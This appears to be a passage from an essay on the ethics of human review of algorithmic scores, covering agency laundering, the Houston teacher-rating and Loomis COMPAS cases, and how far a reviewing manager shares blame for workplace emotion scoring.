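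A caseworker could read the file, write down her decision and reasons, and only then see the software's score. If she isn't allowed to change her decision afterwards, the score can't have influenced it, and the claimant has had a fair human judgement. If she is allowed to change it, the score matters only in the cases where she does. If she changes five decisions in 100 and all five become harsher, the score has only made decisions worse for claimants, which an average across all 100 would hide. Letting her change decisions only in the claimant's favour would prevent that, though some undeserving claimants would benefit.

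A call-centre manager's independent judgment does not make it less intrusive to score workers' anger. If she writes her appraisals without ever using the scores, the employer has even less excuse for producing them.

### Agency laundering

Human review can also add a wrong of its own, by making it harder to find out who is responsible for what happened. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this to money laundering, in which criminals hide illegal income by mixing it with legal income. On their definition, someone launders her agency if all five of these conditions hold:

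- She is morally responsible for some area of activity.
- She ensures that something or someone else plays a part in causing what happens there.
- She suggests that this other party has a morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
- By doing so, she obscures how far she herself caused the result.
- She therefore fails to account properly for events for which she is responsible.

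In their main example, which involves no technology, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do so but fears her colleagues' anger, so she appoints a committee of people she knows will vote to abolish it, then tells everyone that the committee decided. Abolishing the subject may have been justified, but she wronged her colleagues by leaving them unable to ask for her real reasons. If she had handed the decision to an ordinary committee because she believed in departmental democracy, she would not have laundered anything, even if she had correctly predicted the vote. She would owe her colleagues an explanation only for setting up the committee, and she could give an honest one.

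Software often fills the committee's role. Houston's school district used a company's statistical program to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and in the first three years the district removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues argue that a pupil's progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, so the district gave the teachers it removed a faulty explanation. The district also would not correct individual scores, because it would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for all teachers, and other teachers' scores might have changed.

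But the definition also allows a person to play that part, so laundering can happen through a reviewer. In the call centre, the employer bought the software, set the threshold for alerts and decided how many the manager must check each day. When an agent complains, the employer says that an experienced manager makes every decision. The agent then argues with the manager about one clip, and nobody has to explain why a camera is on his face. The manager can also shift responsibility to the software by telling the agent that the system flagged him.

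Rubel and colleagues also describe how a reviewer can avoid laundering agency. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when giving Loomis a long sentence, but also cited Loomis's conduct and record. The state's supreme court accepted the sentence because these independent factors supported it, and told judges not to let such scores determine whether or how long someone goes to prison. The judge therefore remained answerable for his own reasons. If he had written only that he agreed with COMPAS, he would have been laundering his agency, even if he had privately thought hard about the case.

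This test has a weakness, which Rubel and colleagues partly concede. The judge had seen the score before he gave his reasons, and may have unknowingly found reasons to fit it. His account would then not show how much the program had influenced him. A judge who wrote down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report would give much better evidence that his reasons were his own.

### Does the reviewer share the blame?

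Employers may blame reviewers for failures the reviewers couldn't have prevented, a problem known as the moral crumple zone. But reviewers can still be to blame in other cases. Rubel and colleagues hold someone morally responsible for an outcome if she had a relevant duty, helped to cause the outcome, and had the capacity to act responsibly, including access to the relevant information. A manager who has ten minutes and clear evidence that an alert is false, but keeps it anyway, meets all three conditions. If she had only ten seconds and a blurred picture, she probably lacked the information she needed.

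Eggert argues that the main moral effect of human control is to turn a harm caused by a machine into a person's failure to prevent it. Before the call centre appointed the manager, the employer was responsible for a false alert in an agent's file. Afterwards, the manager may also be responsible, for failing to stop it. But people can only have a duty to do what they can do. She can stop a false alert from entering the file, but she cannot prevent the inference behind it. If she shares the blame for the intrusion, it must be for helping the practice to continue.

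How much she helps depends partly on what would happen if she resigned. Suppose she discards 60 false alerts a day and her replacement would discard 20. If the employer would run the system anyway, her resignation would put 40 more false alerts a day into agents' files, and staying may be the kinder choice. If the employer could not keep the system without a reviewer, perhaps because its lawyers or the staff would object, her work lets the employer score all the agents, and doing it well makes the system look more respectable.

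A reviewer's blame also depends on whether she knows enough to judge the practice. A new recruit who believes she is checking a safety system is much less to blame than a personnel director who has read the legal advice. Financial pressure also reduces blame, because it is unfair to expect someone with no savings to give up her job over a practice that her employer designed and could end at any time.

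Sharing responsibility for a wrong doesn't make anyone less responsible for it. If two people steal a piano together, each has helped to steal the whole piano. The employer is no less to blame because the manager is partly to blame as well, and it can't reduce its guilt by hiring more reviewers. A manager who decides to stay can at least refuse to help her employer justify the software. She can tell the agents what it does and object when her employer cites her checks as the reason it is acceptable.
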